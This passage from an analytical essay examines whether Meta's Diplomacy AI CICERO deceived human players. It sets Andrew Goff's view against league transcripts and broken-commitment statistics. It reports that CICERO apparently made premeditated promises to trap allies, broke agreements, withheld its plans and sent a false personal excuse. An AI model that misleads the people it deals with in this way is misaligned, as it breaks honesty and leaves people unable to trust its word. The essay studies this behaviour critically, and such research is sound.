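More recent work relies less on human opponents. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training. They rewrote the description of the board until a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish a match. They mainly compared models with each other, and the larger ones played best. *DipLLM* (2025) presents a language model for the no-press game and tests it against other programs, including CICERO with its search switched off. The model averaged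 23.0 percent of the score when it played one power and copies of an opposing program played the other six. Such tests are easy to repeat, but they can't show whether a person would trust the program, and CICERO's own trials against imitation programs had already shown that artificial opponents can give very misleading results.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses experts differently, drawing on professional players to describe what was new in Meta's agents. Diplodocus, the no-press program from 2022, once entered an Austrian home center early in a game, a move that people in that variant often treat as an act of war. It would also abandon areas that a person would think vital and push into ones that were easier to hold. Zijlstra reports a different sort of strategic innovation in CICERO. Only someone who knows how people normally play would notice these differences, which would not be visible in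 a league table.

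## Goff's account of how CICERO played and whether it lied

Goff has described CICERO as a patient player that rarely attacked its allies and lied only by accident. CICERO's design mostly supports this description, but transcripts from the league include promises that look like deliberate traps. Goff and CICERO's critics also use the word "lie" differently, so they disagree less than they seem to.

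### What Goff said

In one of the 2022 videos on Meta AI's gameplay page, "Andrew" and "Noam" discuss how patience, focus and empathy make CICERO "an exceptional player", according to the caption. Another video, "Using honesty as a tactic", presents honesty as one of CICERO's strengths.

"Empathy" has a fairly modest meaning here. When CICERO proposed moves to another player, it considered only those at least a tenth as likely as that player's most likely choice, and picked whichever of them was best for CICERO. Its proposals therefore tended to suit the other player as well.

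Goff discussed revenge in the Reddit session of December 8, 2022, saying that CICERO, like strong human players, does not let frustration affect its decisions. But Noam Brown, also writing as MetaAI_Official, added in the same session that if CICERO is certain to lose whatever it does, all its moves have the same expected value, so its choice depends only on the penalty for departing from human habits. It then plays as a person might, which can include retaliating against whoever attacked it.

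Alexander Miller had written that CICERO might change its mind but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. In that session, Goff called this "spot on" and wrote that CICERO "only ever 'lied' by accident". His evidence was that "you could see when it sent messages it meant them", and that it genuinely changed its plan later.

In Virginia Heffernan's October 2023 Wired article, Goff says that CICERO does stab, "just rarely", and that the lesson of game theory is "Don't lie". This is consistent with his Reddit comment, because a player can stab an ally without lying.

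Suppose Italy and Austria have been allies for three years. Italy has an army in Venice, and Austria has left the neighboring center of Trieste empty. If Italy promises to keep the army in Venice while already planning to take Trieste, it is lying. If Italy makes the promise sincerely, then hears that Russia is about to attack Austria and decides to join in, it has changed its plan. Italy could also plan the attack from the start but stay silent about it, writing to Austria only about Turkey. All three are stabs, because Austria loses Trieste to an ally.

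The person playing Austria can't easily tell a lie from a change of plan, but Goff could sometimes see what CICERO was planning between sending a message and making its move.

### How far the design supports him

The team's main protection against lying was how it labeled the training messages. If a human player wrote "I'll hold in Venice" and then attacked Trieste, labeling the message with the player's actual orders would have taught the language model to write peaceful messages when planning an attack. The team instead used a separate model to predict the orders that a message implied, so the label for this one would be to hold.

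That labeling model could have learned from people's lies. To reduce this risk, the team estimated how likely each turn was to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and left the 5 percent with the highest estimates out of the labeling model's training data.

Bakhtin and colleagues explain that during play, the planner chose a single set of moves for CICERO to keep its messages consistent with its behavior. For the current turn, this is good evidence for Goff's claim, because CICERO had no step in which it chose a false plan to tell its victim.

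Promises about later turns were different because the planner chose moves only for the current turn, and a model that imitated people supplied the later ones. If CICERO promised to support England next spring, the promise reflected what a human player in its position might plan. The planner had not calculated whether that support would be a good move in spring, so CICERO could hardly have meant the promise in the sense Goff described.

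Even within a turn, a promise did not bind CICERO very tightly. At the end of the planning process it chose the orders $a_i$ with the highest value of

$$u_i(a_i,\pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a_i)$$

The first term is CICERO's expected score, and $\tau_i(a_i)$ is the probability that a person would give those orders after the same conversation. The team set $\lambda$ to 0.003. Suppose that, after a promise to hold in Venice, a person would be 100 times as likely to hold as to attack. The attack then carries an extra penalty of

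$$0.003 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.014$$

CICERO would therefore attack if doing so raised its expected share of the score by more than about 1.4 percentage points. That is a low threshold for breaking its word, since an average player scores 14.3 percent. A message from a third player could easily change CICERO's predictions enough to make the attack worthwhile.

CICERO could also contradict a plan it still held, because the language model didn't always follow its instructions. The filter for such contradictions missed some; Jonathan Gray, another of the researchers, wrote on Reddit that it removed "the most egregious cases". A contradiction that got through would be a lie by the strict definition, though an accidental one.

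CICERO's silence was partly deliberate. Brown wrote that if CICERO chose to attack a player, "it might strategically withhold details of its plans" from them. The value filter made this more likely by discarding messages that would help that player defend. The filter did not check whether messages were true, so it would have tended to keep a candidate message that happened to mislead the recipient in a way that helped CICERO.

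*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* explains that CICERO tries to communicate its actual intent but can still behave treacherously, because it can omit information and change its plans mid-conversation.

### Does good play require stabbing?

Conor Kostick, an Irish novelist and Diplomacy player, disagrees and considers stabbing integral to the game. He has good grounds under the rules and the league's scoring, because a player who never turned on an ally would give up many chances to win. Goff answers that CICERO does stab, just not often, so the two mainly disagree about how often stabbing is worthwhile.

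"Don't lie" is sound advice for much of a game, but game theory doesn't support it as a general rule. Let $g$ be what a player gains immediately from a lie, $p$ the chance that others discover it and respond, and $L$ the cost of their response. The lie pays if

$$g > pL$$

Early in the game $L$ is large, because a player who loses an ally may go without help for years. Miller gave much the same reason on Reddit for why the best players seldom lie. But CICERO's league games ended after 1908, so nobody could be punished within the game for what they did on the last turn. Players also could not see one another's usernames, which made it harder to carry a grudge into the next game.

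The team built the link between messages and plans into CICERO. The system never weighed the long-term effects of its messages, so it did not discover honesty that way. Adam Lerer's explanation, that CICERO handled lying badly, was more practical than Goff's. It is plausible, since to lie usefully a player has to stay consistent through several messages and judge whether the victim believes the lie.

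### The league transcripts

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) present the most serious challenge to Goff's account in *AI Deception*, a survey of AI systems that have learned to deceive people. They examined transcripts of CICERO's games and concluded that CICERO was "an expert liar". Their main example is a league game in which CICERO played France and finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

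CICERO agreed with Germany to attack England in the North Sea. It then offered England help and, once England seemed convinced, reported back to Germany. Park and colleagues call this "premeditated deception" and argue that a change of mind cannot explain it, because CICERO approached England only after making the plan with Germany.

The description of the promise in *AI Deception* changed between versions. In the 2023 version, CICERO offers to defend England if anyone invades the North Sea. In the later journal version, CICERO offers to support England's move from the North Sea to Belgium, but instead attacks England in Belgium at the end of the turn.

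In the later version, CICERO may have trapped England without quite lying. If the English fleet went to Belgium, the North Sea would be empty for Germany. CICERO could therefore have really intended to support England's move when it made the offer, because the move also suited the plan with Germany. It might then have decided that attacking Belgium was better still.

CICERO could also have dropped the German plan and returned to it later, since it recalculated its intent after every message. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception. It cites CICERO's message telling Germany that England thought it had French support. By then CICERO was evidently prepared to exploit England's mistake, whatever it had intended earlier.

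The essay compares two prospective flatmates who promise to move in with you. One has already signed for another apartment. The other means the promise but then gets a job in another town. The essay argues that even the second should tell you promptly, so that you can make other arrangements. CICERO could also change its plan and leave an ally relying on the old one, so this is a good objection to treating every change of mind as harmless.

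The essay is less convincing when it argues that CICERO's mix of honesty and deception must be close to the best one for winning. CICERO did well, but its training didn't compare different amounts of deception, so a more honest version might have done better or worse.

Park and colleagues also describe broken agreements. As France, CICERO agreed with England to keep an area free of units, but soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and said it had expected Russia to betray it. Such agreements usually cover several turns, so they depended on the part of CICERO's intent that came from imitation. A LessWrong commenter quoted in the essay suggested that when CICERO promised to keep Galicia empty, it might just have been using a phrase that successful players use in that position.

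Another of their examples is the message about a girlfriend that CICERO sent after a ten-minute outage. They suggest the excuse may have helped CICERO by making it seem human. But players often wrote about their personal lives in the games CICERO learned from, and the team treated such messages as errors to block. The statement was certainly false, but it wasn't about CICERO's plans and is poor evidence of a strategy.

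Two details of their case against Meta need correcting. They say the team trained CICERO on a "truthful" subset of the data, but the team used that subset only for the model that labeled messages and trained the language model on a much wider set. They also quote researcher Mike Lewis's statement that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab", but Lewis had explained that its messages matched the actions it planned at the time and that it sometimes changed its plans.

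The messages alone do not show whether CICERO was already planning to attack England when it offered support. A record of its intent at that moment would settle the question. Whether a sincere promise becomes deception when the sender quietly abandons it depends on the definition. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and they do not require the system to have beliefs or intentions of its own. Goff was asking whether CICERO meant the message when it sent it. A series of sincere promises, each dropped without warning when something better came up, could therefore be deception under Park and colleagues' definition even if none of them was a lie by Goff's standard.

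Meta did not contest the claim about CICERO's deceptions when Agence France-Presse asked about it, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Meta said CICERO was "purely a research project" and that the company had no plans to use the research in its products. Goff does not seem to have responded publicly to the transcripts.

### Counting broken promises

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* offers better evidence of how often CICERO misled people than a few striking conversations can, because it draws on 24 games with 27,665 messages. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of CICERO took the other seats. Turns lasted ten minutes, and the players knew they were facing a bot.

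The researchers used a language parser to turn messages into proposed moves. If a player promised or agreed to a move and did not make it, the program counted a broken commitment. To measure persuasion, they asked people to enter their planned moves before each negotiation and recorded CICERO's plans at the same point. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient had not planned the move but then made it.

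| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 (0.58%) | 7.0% |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 (1.22%) | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.54%) | 21.1% |

CICERO broke fewer commitments per message than people did, which fits Goff's description of an unusually honest player. But it also wrote far more messages, and the number of broken commitments per player per game was nearly the same. CICERO broke 130 commitments in 99 appearances, or about 1.3 per appearance, while humans broke 98 in 69 appearances, or about 1.4.

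These counts are also rough. In a check of about 4,800 messages, the program found 71 percent of the real broken commitments, but only 51 percent of the ones it flagged were real. It could not detect a false promise of a general alliance, and it looked back only one message, so it missed plans developed over a longer conversation. The counts are expressed as percentages of all messages, most of which promise nothing, so they do not show what share of its promises CICERO kept.

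More importantly for Goff's claim, the program compared each promise with the final orders, not with what CICERO intended when it made the promise, so it counted an unannounced change of plan as a broken commitment. The results suggest that CICERO misled people less often per message than human players misled others, but they don't show whether it did so "by accident".

People also labeled their own messages and marked 318 as lies, 273 of them sent to CICERO and 45 to other people. The researchers report these as 3.7 and 0.6 percent of all the messages people sent. Dividing instead by the messages sent to each kind of recipient gives about 5.3 and 2.0 percent, a smaller but still clear difference. The researchers think people lied to CICERO more because they believed it would not hold a grudge. If so, the lack of vengefulness that Goff admired also made CICERO safer to deceive.

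The players, however, thought that 14.4 percent of CICERO's messages were lies, compared with 7.1 percent of those from other people. But they were poor judges and correctly identified only five of the lies that people told one another. CICERO's mistakes and sudden changes of plan may have looked like dishonesty to players who knew a bot was in the game.

The persuasion results make it harder to credit CICERO's success to honesty. Both CICERO and people tried to persuade someone in about 8 percent of their messages, but people succeeded with other people about twice as often as CICERO did. CICERO still won 20 of the 24 games. In another 180 games among copies of CICERO, the best form of communication added only about 0.2 supply centers, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. These results suggest that CICERO could win without a benefit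 from honesty, but they don't rule out such a benefit in human games, because copies of CICERO don't respond to trust as people do.

*Should I Trust You? (2025)* uses one of CICERO's reward models, which evaluates positions, to identify proposed moves that are likely to be deceptive. The aim is to measure what the deceiver would gain and the victim would lose. This could help a player decide whether to trust an offer like the one CICERO made to England, but it would not show whether CICERO meant that offer.
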